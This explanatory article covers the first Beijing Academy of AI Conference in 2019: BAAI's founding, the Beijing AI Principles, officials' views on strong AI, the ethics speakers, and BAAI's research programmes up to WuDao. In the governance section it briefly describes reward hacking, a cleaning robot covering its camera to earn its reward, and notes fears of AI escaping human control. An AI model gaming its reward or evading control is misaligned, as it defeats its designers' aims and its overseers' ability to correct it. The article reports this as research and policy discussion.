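# The first Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence Conference (2019)

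## What was the conference, and who organised it?

The BAAI Conference (智源大会) is an annual meeting of artificial intelligence researchers in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research body also called the Zhiyuan Institute, held the first one at the National Convention Center on October 31 and November 1, 2019. More than 1,500 researchers from universities, institutes and companies came, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu's report of the opening day, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). The organisers had invited over 100 experts from the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore, the Netherlands and China. BAAI was not yet a year old. Five months before the conference, it had released the Beijing AI Principles, fifteen principles for the research, use and governance of AI. One of the conference's nine forums was on ethics.

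The academy grew out of national policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. The English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls for China to draw level with the world's advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips, and that its supply of top talent fell far short of demand.

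They also promised AI laws, ethical norms and some capacity for security assessment, but only in initial form by 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, with ambitious goals, a lot of money and very little regulation. The first BAAI Conference was held near the end of that period.

### The founding of BAAI

The national plan left much of the work to localities, which were to build their own AI industry clusters. Institutions across the country acted on this, and DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) cites as a prime example the Beijing area, where many universities and technology companies are concentrated.

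On November 14, 2018, Beijing issued an action plan for AI (the Zhiyuan Action Plan) and set up a research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), to carry it out, according to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018). BAAI was to build an open AI service platform, with local universities and leading companies taking part. The wider plan covered joint laboratories, training and academic exchange. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor of Beijing, Chen Jining, attended the unveiling at a technology transfer convention, according to Deng's *Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Huang, who headed the computer science department at Peking University, became dean. The city had already created similar institutes for brain research and quantum information.

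Sources differ slightly on who founded the academy. DigiChina credits the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an attendee's account, names the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the government of Haidian, the Beijing district where Peking University and Tsinghua University have their campuses, and gives the ministry a supporting role. The second account fits the funding better, since the city and district provided most of the support, with the ministry's approval. In spring 2019, a deputy director of the city's science commission said that it had provided 340 million yuan (about 50 million US dollars) over 2018 and 2019, while Haidian had supplied office space and help with recruitment policy, as Huanqiu (2019) reported from an earlier BAAI event. The same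 official said the city would still seek the ministry's support for national projects.

Huanqiu listed the partners as Peking University, Tsinghua University, the search company Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the computer vision company Megvii and the delivery company Meituan. ChinAI left out ByteDance and Meituan and added the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both lists seem to be partial, so the differences probably mean little.

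BAAI describes its task as long-term research on the fundamentals of AI, and says it wants scientists to explore "no man's land". The State Council had complained of a similar gap in basic theory in 2017. When BAAI was three years old, Beijing Daily reported that it aimed to be among the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade, and for Beijing to rank among the top three AI cities by 2028.

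### What survives of the two days

Nearly everything in the public record about the conference comes from two accounts, which need careful reading. Huanqiu published its report on the first day, after the opening session but before most of the programme. Its passages on the forums and side events therefore describe only what BAAI planned. Readers who treat them as a record of what happened will credit the conference with meetings and talks that nobody has described.

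The dispatch in ChinAI appeared the following week. ChinAI is a newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI, run by Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford. The contributor, who asked to stay anonymous, attended the conference, so the dispatch is the better source for what it covers. It mentions technical presentations and discussions of ethics and governance, but it describes only four speeches from the opening session, all by officials or heads of public institutes: Li Meng, vice-minister of science and technology; Yin Yong, vice-mayor of Beijing; Huang Tiejun; and Gao Wen, director of the government-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

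Both accounts give attendance as 1,500 people and list the same seven countries in the same order. They most likely took their numbers from the organisers, so the second does little to confirm the first. The attendance figure was also published before the second day had begun, so it is at best a count of registrations or of the opening crowd.

### A meeting for insiders

BAAI advertised the conference as 内行的AI盛会, roughly "an AI gathering for insiders". A 内行 is someone who knows a trade from within, not a layman. By 2019 China had many AI events aimed at investors, officials and the press, and the slogan set this one apart from them. Huanqiu paraphrased the organisers as promising a return to AI technology itself.

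Huang gave his reasons in the opening session. He said people should keep a clear head during the AI boom and recognise that the field was still at an early stage and needed patient work on its foundations. He hoped the conference would give researchers a place to discuss frontier research calmly and in depth. He also presented it as the main event in a year-round programme, since BAAI was building an online community for researchers, engineers and students, and running talks, salons and paper-reading sessions.

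The list of forums mostly bears him out. Huanqiu gave nine. Seven dealt with research:

- the mathematical foundations of AI
- data, knowledge and cognitive reasoning
- intelligent architectures and chips
- natural language processing
- machine learning
- intelligent information retrieval and mining
- brain science and AI

The eighth forum was on autonomous driving, the only one about an application, and the ninth was on AI ethics, safety and governance. The programme partly reflected BAAI's existing funding. Five of the seven research topics match, almost word for word, the fields in which it was already supporting its Zhiyuan Scholars, researchers who receive BAAI money while staying at their own universities and institutes.

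The guests included researchers such as the statistician Donald Rubin, formerly of Harvard; Thorsten Joachims of Cornell, who works on machine learning; Qiang Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; and Kevin Knight, a specialist in language processing at the University of Southern California and the ride-hailing company Didi. Guests who worked on ethics, which had its own forum, included Wendell Wallach of Yale, Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft and Danit Gal of Cambridge.

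Besides "calm discussion among insiders", the organisers wanted what Huanqiu called an academic calling card for Beijing. They set up an exhibition area where Baidu, the retailer JD.com, Megvii and the chip designer Cambricon could show their products next to work by the Zhiyuan Scholars. The final of a medical AI competition was to run alongside the conference. Ten of the 85 entries, which came from 22 of the city's public hospitals, had reached the final.

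BAAI had also recruited an academic advisory committee, which was due to hold its first meeting during the conference. Huanqiu put the membership at seven and named six:

- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, the chair
- Gao Wen, named here as a Peking University academician
- John Hopcroft, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science
- Michael I. Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley
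- Song-Chun Zhu of the University of California, Los Angeles
- Steve Furber of the University of Manchester

Four of the six worked or had made their names outside China, a strong group for an institute eleven months old. It is unclear how much advice they gave, because the opening-day report could only announce the meeting and the attendee's dispatch does not mention it.

### The opening session

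Zhang Hongjiang, the chair of BAAI's board, presided. Li Meng spoke for the ministry and Yin Yong for the city. Yin said he hoped BAAI would become a platform for top scientists from around the world, but much of his speech was about Beijing's business climate. The World Bank had just published its annual ranking of how easy it is to do business in 190 economies, and China had climbed 15 places to 31st. Yin said Beijing alone would have ranked about 28th. He also described the city's telephone hotline, which now took requests from companies as well as residents, and a scheme that gave companies their own "service steward" in the bureaucracy. The subject makes more sense as a pitch to the foreign guests, whom he invited to bring their research to Beijing, than as a speech to insiders.

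Huang then reviewed BAAI's first year. He unveiled a new centre for open data with Xu Qiang of the city's science commission and Tang Jie, BAAI's academic vice-dean. Tang was to direct the centre. Gao Wen described a computing platform that his Shenzhen laboratory was building.

Huanqiu recorded only titles and names from the scientific part of the session. The most ambitious title was Song-Chun Zhu's "Towards artificial general intelligence: from big data to big tasks". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. There is no record of what Zhu said in Beijing, but he had given a talk on the same theme in Hong Kong two weeks earlier, and the abstract that HKUST (2019) published explains the title. Zhu called the deep learning of the day "big-data for small-task" and wanted to replace it with "small-data for big-task".

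In spring 2019 BAAI and Megvii released Objects365, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs in which people had drawn some ten million boxes around objects of 365 everyday kinds. A program trained on it learns to find those kinds of object in a picture. That is a lot of data for one narrow skill, and teaching the program a different one, such as working out why a person in the picture is reaching for a cup, means gathering a new collection and starting again. Zhu wanted systems that would learn from few examples and apply what they had learned to a wide range of tasks. To build them, he wanted to unite vision, language, cognition, learning and robotics, which had grown into separate fields, in a single framework that included common-sense reasoning about scenes and a way for the machine to explain itself to the people working with it. If he made the same case in Beijing, he was arguing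 that the field should abandon the approach behind one of his hosts' proudest first-year products.

The diagnosis was reasonable for 2019, when most deployed systems did one job each, but the remedy has fared less well. Neither of Zhu's phrases describes large language models, which use big data for big tasks. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text, and a single model can then translate, write programs and answer questions on almost anything. In a January 2025 interview, which CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises, Zhu still argued that China should explore several routes to general AI at once, including models of human cognition and "small data", and should not simply follow the American focus on large language models.

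The next item was a dialogue on where research in natural language processing should go. The speakers were Christopher Manning, head of Stanford's AI laboratory, and Bowen Zhou, a vice-president of JD.com who also directed a laboratory that JD.com shared with BAAI. Neither Huanqiu nor the attendee reported what they said. *A few talks by Christopher Manning*, a selective list on Manning's website, does not include the dialogue. Its two entries for the 2019–20 academic year are both about the linguistic structure that neural networks pick up when they learn to represent words in context. He was evidently thinking about this at the time, but it would be a guess to say that he discussed it in Beijing.

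The panel was on what AI can and cannot do (人工智能的能与不能). The panelists were Zhang Bo, Tang Jie and Liu Zhiyuan from Tsinghua, Wen Jirong from Renmin University, and Zhu. Again, only the topic and the names survive. At least three of the five held positions at BAAI, Zhang and Zhu on the advisory committee and Tang as vice-dean, so the panel was largely the institute's own circle discussing the limits of their field. The only published answer to the panel's question from that session came from a government official, Li Meng, who told the audience that strong AI, meaning AI with general, human-like ability, was still fairly far off.

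## What was said about AI ethics, safety and governance?

Before the conference, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had called for research on the risks of strong AI in the Beijing AI Principles of May 25, 2019. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, led the drafting. Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the text the same day. So did an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). Zeng said the drafters wanted a dialogue with the rest of the world.

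### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) contain seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Most resemble principles that Google, the OECD and others had already published. Under the Beijing principles, AI should serve humanity, respect privacy and dignity, reduce discrimination and benefit people whom developers might otherwise neglect. Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended. People whose interests a system affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. Everyone should be cautious about applications that could have huge effects on jobs.

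Control Risks, one of the principles on research, says developers should keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems to protect the data, the system itself and its surroundings. For a delivery robot, that would mean keeping customers' addresses private, keeping hackers out of the controls and avoiding collisions with people. The text sets no thresholds and doesn't name anyone to check compliance.

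Harmony and Cooperation, in the governance group, calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and countries to avoid a "malicious AI race". The drafters did not define the term, but they probably meant a race in which rivals skimp on safety or try to hurt one another to get ahead. The principle is in some tension with BAAI's purpose of helping China lead the world in AI. A country can compete without malice, but the principle gives no test for when competition becomes malicious.

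The same principle refers to a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Danit Gal, a foreign guest at the conference, reported Zeng's explanation of the phrase in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. The phrase comes from the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which living things evolve together rather than compete, and Zeng thought it especially relevant to how people and machines interact.

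Long-term Planning, the last of the fifteen principles, encourages continued research into the risks of "Augmented Intelligence", AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It also calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial, but gives no estimate of when these risks might become relevant.

Foreign readers noticed the clause at once. Clark (2019) listed it among the notable ones in a newsletter that June. The technology news site TechNode cited it as a reason to think the Beijing text had more substance than the principles the OECD had released the same week. Gal overstated the case by calling the long-term outlook unique among the world's AI principles, since OpenAI's charter of April 2018 was entirely about AGI and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 had covered both superintelligence and an arms race. The Beijing text was unusual because its backer was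 an academy with support from a Chinese ministry. TechNode called it the first public-sector declaration of AI principles from China, but noted that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed it.

### Were the principles too vague to enforce?

Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use* objected that the principles are worded so generally that people can interpret them in quite different ways. TechNode complained that no such list of principles explained, in technical detail, how to build a system that follows it. TechNode also believed the drafters were sincere, but found it hard to take the principles seriously while the state was running the Skynet and Sharp Eyes surveillance programmes. State-funded Chinese researchers had also published a paper in 2018 on models that could identify a person's ethnicity.

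Better engineering can help with the first complaint but does little for the second. A program that recognises ethnicity equally well in every group would pass some tests of fairness and still be a tool for profiling.

The drafters had partly conceded the first complaint, since one of their principles, Subdivision and Implementation, calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields. BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, then helped to write a much fuller answer. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveys technical ways to put such principles into practice, though it does not reply to the critics by name. Its reference list gives December 18, 2019 as the access date for web pages, so the paper is probably a fair guide to Huang's thinking around the time of the conference.

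They hoped federated learning would protect privacy. Developers normally gather everyone's data in one place to train a model, but in federated learning the participants train a shared model together while the data stay where they are. This can work for two banks with the same kinds of records on different customers, or for a bank and a shop that hold different data about the same customers. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, had already released open-source software for it.

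A change to a street scene too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network miss the pedestrians. Engineers can test a network's safety by generating such images, but they can never try every possible change. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network will behave properly for every input in some range. Exact methods take too much computing for large networks. Faster methods overestimate the range of outputs a network can produce, so they raise false alarms when that range includes bad outputs that could never occur. Wu and colleagues concluded that nobody had a method that worked at the scale of modern deep learning.

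Definitions of fairness conflict. Under one definition, a lender should approve the same share of applicants in each ethnic group, while under another it should treat similar applicants alike. If one group has lower incomes on average, the lender may be unable to do both. Wu and colleagues left which definition to use as an open research question. They added that the main international conference on fairness in AI was not well known among Chinese researchers.

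The paper also briefly discusses AGI. In the research it cites, designers express human values as a reward and train a system to earn as much of it as possible. Wu and colleagues saw several obstacles to this approach. Most values are difficult to write as a formula. The public's answers to surveys about moral dilemmas may not match how people behave. A system can also earn the reward in a way its designers never intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera.

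The first complaint got a serious but discouraging answer. Some tools existed, but Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they were too immature for widespread commercial use. The second complaint got no answer. Wu and colleagues mentioned facial recognition as something attackers might impair, and their toolkit would help protect it, but nothing in the toolkit would stop an owner from using the system for surveillance.

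### Li Meng on strong AI

In June 2019, before the conference, an expert group under the science ministry issued a national counterpart to Beijing's principles, a set of governance principles for "responsible AI". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) put them into English. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* called the eight principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics so far. Huanqiu reported that Li cited them in his opening speech, along with the national committee that the government had set up for AI governance.

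He then warned against two mistakes. The first, which he called 泛化 (literally "generalising"), was taking the present for the future. People who make this mistake assume from today's limited tools that AI will never be much more, and miss its strategic importance. The second, 神化 ("deifying"), was taking the future for the present. People who make this mistake believe that strong AI will arrive very soon, before anything is ready for it, and become afraid. Li wanted his audience to avoid both, since weak AI still accounted for most applications.

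Much of this was advice about perseverance. He said researchers should resist temptation and keep working on fundamentals and core technologies during an AI "spring", and keep their confidence and push further into applications during a "winter". He also asked for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society.

Strictly speaking, this does not conflict with Long-term Planning. The principle gives no date, and a danger that is decades away can still be worth studying now, particularly if the research will be slow. Dismissing the principle as science fiction would be the first mistake Li listed.

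Li treated fear of strong AI as an error to correct, and Huanqiu's report mentions no proposal from him for dealing with the danger itself. The effects he did want people to watch were of a kind that weak AI was already having. An official who left the hall wondering what to fund would have thought of basic research and applications, and probably not of AGI safety. Li's argument also depended on strong AI being far off, but the report gives neither a date nor a reason for thinking so.

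Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke in Beijing three weeks later on a panel with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (Fu, 2020), she also began by saying that super-intelligent AI was a long way off. But she then asked whether China and the United States would work together to protect the world from the risks of technology, or use technology to weaken each other.

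Huang, Li's host, was even more pessimistic. On November 2, the day after the BAAI Conference closed, he gave a talk titled "Awesome 2045-Strong AI may arrive on time" at the Beijing Forum, a separate academic event that Peking University co-hosts every year. He doubted that people would be able to control AI in the future and feared that it would become a threat to them, according to Peking University's *Preparing for the rise of artificial intelligence* (2019). Two days earlier he had told his own conference that AI was still at an early stage. The two statements are consistent if he expected strong AI in 2045, which was 26 years away. Li might also have called that distant, but they differed on whether strong AI was a reason to worry.

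Li has since moved closer to Huang's position. In March 2026, after retiring from the ministry, he told a forum in Beijing that people must firmly prevent AI from gaining the ability to escape human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理* (2026). He still wanted to get past "AGI anxiety" and have people and machines evolve together.

### The forum on ethics, safety and governance

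Huang told the opening session that BAAI had founded a research centre on AI ethics and safety, and he presented the Beijing AI Principles as a "Beijing plan" for guiding the technology. Zeng directed the centre, according to GESDA's *Yi Zeng*. LCFI's *Yi Zeng*, his profile at a Cambridge research centre, gives the BAAI centre's name with "Sustainable Development" in place of "Safety". In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding doubted that BAAI was adding much to technical research, but he made an exception for its work on ethics and safety. By 2025 Zeng was also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025).

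No public account describes the talks at the conference's forum on AI ethics, safety and governance. Huanqiu had announced Wallach, van den Hoven and Gal as speakers at the conference, but the views below come from other occasions, mostly in 2019.

**Wendell Wallach** had been pressing for international governance of AI since at least that March, when he discussed it and China's Social Credit System on Carnegie Council's *Global Ethics Weekly* (2019). Two weeks after the conference, he explained his reasoning at length in the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019). He began with David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easiest to regulate when it is new, before anyone knows what it will do to society. By the time people know, it is too entrenched to change easily. Wallach's example was social media, which had spread everywhere before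 people realised how it could be used to undermine democracy.

Wallach proposed a "governance coordinating committee" that would follow a field as it developed, bring the interested parties together and look for problems that nobody was handling. It would try the lightest remedy first, starting with a technical fix, then self-regulation by companies, then "soft law", meaning standards and codes of conduct without legal force. This would suit the Beijing principle of Adaptation and Moderation, under which governance should keep pace with AI without getting in its way. The principle doesn't assign this job to anyone, and Wallach's committee could do it. But such a committee has no power to compel anyone. Wallach admitted that people kept telling him somebody should set one up, and nobody had. He was organising an international congress in Prague for April 2020 to prompt action, and in December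 2019 he gave a talk, *Beyond Principles and Policy Proposals*, at a leading machine learning conference.

Wallach's view of strong AI was close to Li's. His background was in machine ethics, which tries to give computers procedures for weighing ethical considerations in situations their designers did not foresee. He contrasted this with research on value alignment, which had started by assuming a very capable system and asking how to make its values match human ones. He said of such systems, "We just aren't there", and he thought both fields had advanced beyond what anyone could build.

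**Jeroen van den Hoven** wanted to deal with ethics at the design stage. He argued in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Ethics on the AI Drawing Board* (2019) that a product should have specifications for moral considerations and for who is responsible, as well as technical ones. A year earlier he had told a European science meeting that digital technology "desperately" needed institutions and values to regulate it (Roberts, 2018, *Digital age 'desperately' needs ethical and legal guidelines*).

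He made the case in more detail in a talk at Peking University, which the Berggruen Institute's *AI Ethics* summarises without giving a date. He mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, so the talk can't have been before March 2019. He insisted that people, never machines, must answer for what AI does, and compared holding machines responsible to the old European trials of animals and objects. He wanted designers to remove common excuses such as "I didn't know" and "I had no control". For example, a loan officer can honestly claim not to know why a black-box lending model turned someone down, but not if the model's decisions come with reasons.

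He also spoke of "second-order responsibility", the duty to see that other people meet their responsibilities. The safety of a nuclear plant depends on its chief scientist, but also on the firm that ships the materials and the guard at the gate, and he thought of AI in the same way. Engineers can do much more with this idea than with the instruction to "be responsible". But it assumes that designers want to prevent harm, so it doesn't address TechNode's complaint about surveillance. It also assumes that people can stay in control of what they build, which Huang doubted for strong AI.

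**Danit Gal**, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, studied Chinese AI ethics. In her Nesta essay she described the Beijing principles as applied and hands-on, almost the opposite of TechNode's verdict. The wording of the principles fits TechNode's verdict better, since much of it lists things that people should "consider" or "encourage". Her stronger example was a May 2019 pledge for the AI industry, which included provisions for ethical reviews by companies and for industry supervision, but it was still a draft.

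Gal also drew attention to the ministry's principles, which contain the phrase "human-machine harmony". Most of the world's AI principles put people at the centre, and she found the idea that people and AI shape each other distinctive. The contrast is less sharp in the Beijing text, at least, because its second principle, For Humanity, is that AI research should serve people and conform to their values.

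### The Beijing Forum and a new research centre

Wallach and Zeng also spoke at the Beijing Forum. Peking University's *Educating the future* (2019) notes that the forum opened at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse on November 1, which was also the second day of the BAAI Conference. Wallach was one of the opening keynote speakers, and Zeng spoke on November 3. According to Peking University's *Taking control of the wheel in artificial intelligence* (2019), Zeng described his work on giving a robot a model of itself, which he hoped would help to instil human values in it. He also discussed harmony and the principles released earlier that year.

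Others on that panel would have agreed with Li about fear. Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna warned against "alarmism" and argued that the law can hold someone liable for a machine's actions before philosophers settle who is morally to blame. Mark McKenna of Notre Dame wanted more attention to "current and tractable problems", including the use of AI in policing, a concern similar to TechNode's complaint. Huw Price of Cambridge said that most of the AI revolution was still to come and that failing to plan for the long term would be "a disastrous mistake".

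On November 4, Price and Zeng opened ChinUK, a joint China-UK centre for AI ethics and governance, in Beijing. Gal gave a talk at its first workshop, and Cao Gang, BAAI's deputy director, came to the opening.

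## What did the conference show about China's AI research system?

In 2019 the Chinese government ran much of its AI policy through companies and cities. According to Huanqiu, Li Meng told the opening session that leading AI companies were hosting 15 national "open innovation platforms" and that the science ministry had backed six cities as AI pilot zones. Beijing was the first, followed by Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei. Some counties were to follow. The zones would test technology, policies and effects on society. Beijing and Shenzhen had also set up research bodies, BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, whose heads both spoke that morning.

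### BAAI's first year

BAAI is a "new-type research institution" (新型研发机构), a type that Beijing had issued rules to support in 2018. It mostly funded researchers employed elsewhere, whereas a traditional institute hires researchers and owns what they produce. Huang Tiejun said BAAI did this while protecting the interests of the universities, institutes and companies involved. It had little choice, since these were its partners and would have objected to losing their staff.

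The main tool was the Zhiyuan Scholars scheme, which had places for top scientists, project managers with technical skills, established researchers and young scientists. When BAAI launched the scheme in spring 2019, it promised to let scholars choose their technical approach and make their own decisions about staff, money and equipment, according to Huanqiu. They would receive a lump sum instead of a budget with a fixed amount for each kind of expense. A scholar whose approach failed after six months could drop it and spend the rest of the money on a programmer.

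By the end of October, BAAI had chosen 69 scholars. It had planned to choose 100 in 2019 and 300 over three years, at about 71,000 US dollars a year each, according to ChinAI. The first 69 would cost about 5 million dollars a year, and the full 300 about 21 million. The city's science commission was giving BAAI roughly 25 million dollars a year at the time, so funding all 300 would have taken most of a budget that size.

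Huang was not satisfied with the choices and said the youngest scholar was not young enough, because Turing and Gödel had both done groundbreaking work at 24. Choosing people by their research record tends to exclude 24-year-olds, and only one of the scheme's four categories was for young scholars.

BAAI also planned ten joint laboratories with industry and had opened two. The laboratory with Megvii worked on image recognition and model design, and the one with JD.com worked on systems that hold conversations using more than text. BAAI let whichever institution did the work keep all of the intellectual property, which partners in most joint laboratories share. In return, the laboratories were supposed to open their facilities to outside researchers, and to the public for at least 15 days a year.

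The third part of the programme was data. BAAI had released two datasets, a collection of photographs called Objects365 and a collection of multi-turn conversations, and Huang promised 15 over the next three years. The new open-data centre under Tang Jie was to write standards for sharing data, work on the technology for sharing it and build a platform. This was reasonable work for a public body, because a company that has paid people to label millions of pictures has little reason to give them to its rivals. Someone else has to pay for the labelling or persuade the company to share.

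Yin Yong, the vice-mayor, wanted BAAI to use its new way of working to produce original results of international importance. But Huang's report mostly covered the scholars chosen, laboratories opened and data released, which are means to such results. He could not have been expected to report much more after less than a year.

### Gao Wen and dependence on American technology

Gao Wen's talk was about a different weakness. Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in 2018 as a Guangdong provincial laboratory. Shenzhen funded and managed it. Its partners included the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE and the internet company Tencent.

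His slides, which ChinAI summarised, listed hardware that China lacked. Two American companies, Xilinx and Altera, had nearly 90% of the market for FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Nvidia had nearly 70% of the world market for GPUs, the processors that train most neural networks. Gao also mentioned Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas, which owed its abilities to precise sensors and good motion-control software. The chip figures are market shares, so they don't measure how much of China's own supply was foreign, but they show how few companies Washington would have to restrict. Washington had already begun imposing restrictions in June 2019, when it added the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon to its Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters may not freely supply.

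Gao's answer had two parts, computing and code. The computing part was CloudBrain, a cluster that universities, institutes and smaller companies could use to train models. The first version ran at 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion arithmetic operations a second. Gao expected a machine of 1,000 petaflops, or one exaflop, the following year, which could in principle cut a ten-day training job to one day.

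In practice it depends on how the machine is built. Jeffrey Ding pointed out in the same issue that CloudBrain looked like a set of separate machines, including the Tianhe-2 supercomputer in Guangzhou and a server cluster in Hefei, a thousand kilometres away. When many processors train one model, they must keep exchanging results, and over long distances they spend much of their time waiting. Such a network can run many small jobs at once but handles one very large job poorly. Ding still thought access to computing was a real contribution, and he found Peng Cheng the more interesting of the two institutions.

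Within a month of the conference, Huawei and the laboratory announced plans for the bigger machine, according to CDRinfo's *Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory Plan to Build 1000 PFLOPS Cloud Brain* (2019). The first CloudBrain had used Nvidia's GPUs alongside Chinese chips. Huawei was to provide computing for the new project, and SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* describes a range of Huawei AI computers built around its own Ascend processors. In a later set of slides, *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain* (2020), Gao described using the second machine for large models, which he wanted to release as open source.

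The code part was a website called Zhihui, where programmers could store and share their software. Gao presented it largely as a backup in case the United States cut China off from GitHub, the American site where most of the world's open-source developers keep their code. China was GitHub's second-largest source of users. In December, GitHub's chief operating officer said the company was considering a Chinese subsidiary because of possible US restrictions, according to *GitHub cannot bear to lose the Chinese market* (Zhang, 2019).

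ChinAI's anonymous contributor doubted that either CloudBrain's software or Zhihui would achieve much. The contributor drew on an article by Helen Toner and Lorand Laskai about frameworks, the software libraries that researchers use to build neural networks. Researchers want the framework that their collaborators use, and a widely used framework is better maintained, which attracts more users. The contributor thought the same was true of code-hosting sites. According to TMTPost, GitHub had more than 40 million users in 2019, 80% of them outside the United States. A Chinese programmer who moved to Zhihui would find few of them there.

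This is a good argument against Zhihui as a competitor to GitHub, but a weaker one against Zhihui as a backup, which doesn't need to attract users while GitHub still works. A backup needs copies of the important code and enough people who know how to run the site, though a site that few people use in normal times will probably struggle to maintain either. BAAI later put FlagAI, its toolkit for training large models, into an incubation programme at the Linux Foundation, an American organisation, which supports the contributor's view.

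### What was BAAI contributing?

Ding was harsher about BAAI. He suspected that, apart from its work on ethics and safety, its contribution was mainly public relations, a way to "let the bureaucrats believe they are doing cool AI things". His example was Objects365. Huang had told the conference that BAAI had released the world's largest dataset for object detection, but the paper introducing it came from Megvii, and its supervising author was Megvii's chief scientist. The paper acknowledged support from BAAI and two existing research programmes, one national and one from Beijing. Ding couldn't see what BAAI had added, except perhaps more money or "some sort of coordinating power".

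Megvii must have started work on the dataset well before the launch of its joint laboratory with BAAI, and Ding was almost certainly right on this point. BAAI describes the dataset as a project of that laboratory, and Huanqiu reported that Sun Jian, the chief scientist, presented it that way at the event in spring 2019. But the laboratory was launched at that same event, and the dataset was ready for release the same day.

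The dataset itself was good. Shao's *Objects365* (2019) tested it by training a detection program first on Objects365 and then on COCO, the standard benchmark. The program scored 42 points, while one that trained on COCO six times as long without starting from Objects365 scored 39.3. The dataset is still in use and has grown to about 1.8 million training and validation images, close to the two million that Sun had promised. The software company Ultralytics offers models trained on the original version. Its *Objects365 Dataset* credits "Megvii researchers" but not BAAI.

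Ding also asked why Megvii and JD.com would not simply work with Tsinghua. Part of the answer is that BAAI offered public money and let the company keep the results, while a university might have wanted a share. These ownership terms give a company a reason to sign up, but they don't show that BAAI was doing any science.

### WuDao

A project that began a year later was a better test of China's AI research system than the conference. In October 2020 BAAI gathered more than 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies to train very large models, a project it named WuDao (悟道). City officials approved extra money to buy computing, according to Beijing Daily's *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026). Eight months later BAAI released WuDao 2.0, which handled both text and images. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, compared with 175 billion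 for OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time.

The comparison made headlines, but it is weak evidence of quality, because a model with more parameters can still give worse answers. WuDao matters more as evidence about BAAI. The project needed a lot of money for computing at short notice, and it needed people from institutions that normally competed with one another. BAAI was well placed to supply both because it was funded by the city, controlled its own budget and had no large staff of its own. Money and coordination were the two things Ding had guessed at and dismissed. Objects365 had needed little of either from BAAI, since Megvii had its own.

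Beijing Daily goes further and treats WuDao as the seed of the city's AI industry. Several of the project's leaders and main developers now run well-known companies:

- Tang Jie founded Zhipu.
- Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI.
- Liu Zhiyuan, who sat with Tang on the conference panel about the limits of AI, co-founded ModelBest.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world. It ranked third on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 was the kind of original work Yin Yong wanted people abroad to notice, though a private company produced it.

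It is hard to say how much of that is due to BAAI. Beijing Daily is the city's own newspaper, praising a city policy, and its main source is Huang, who now chairs BAAI's board. It also says the companies sprang up after WuDao, but Zhipu was founded in 2019, before the project began. Tang and Liu were Tsinghua professors with their own research groups, and they would surely have worked on language models without BAAI, but in 2020 they might not have had the computing power to train one at this scale. The experience may have mattered more for younger researchers such as Yang. Huang wanted younger talent, and he seems to have got it through a big shared project rather than the individual grants he was describing in 2019.

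So Ding's criticism fits the BAAI of 2019 well but the BAAI of 2021 badly. He was judging BAAI by a dataset to which its main contribution was funding.

### BAAI under US export controls

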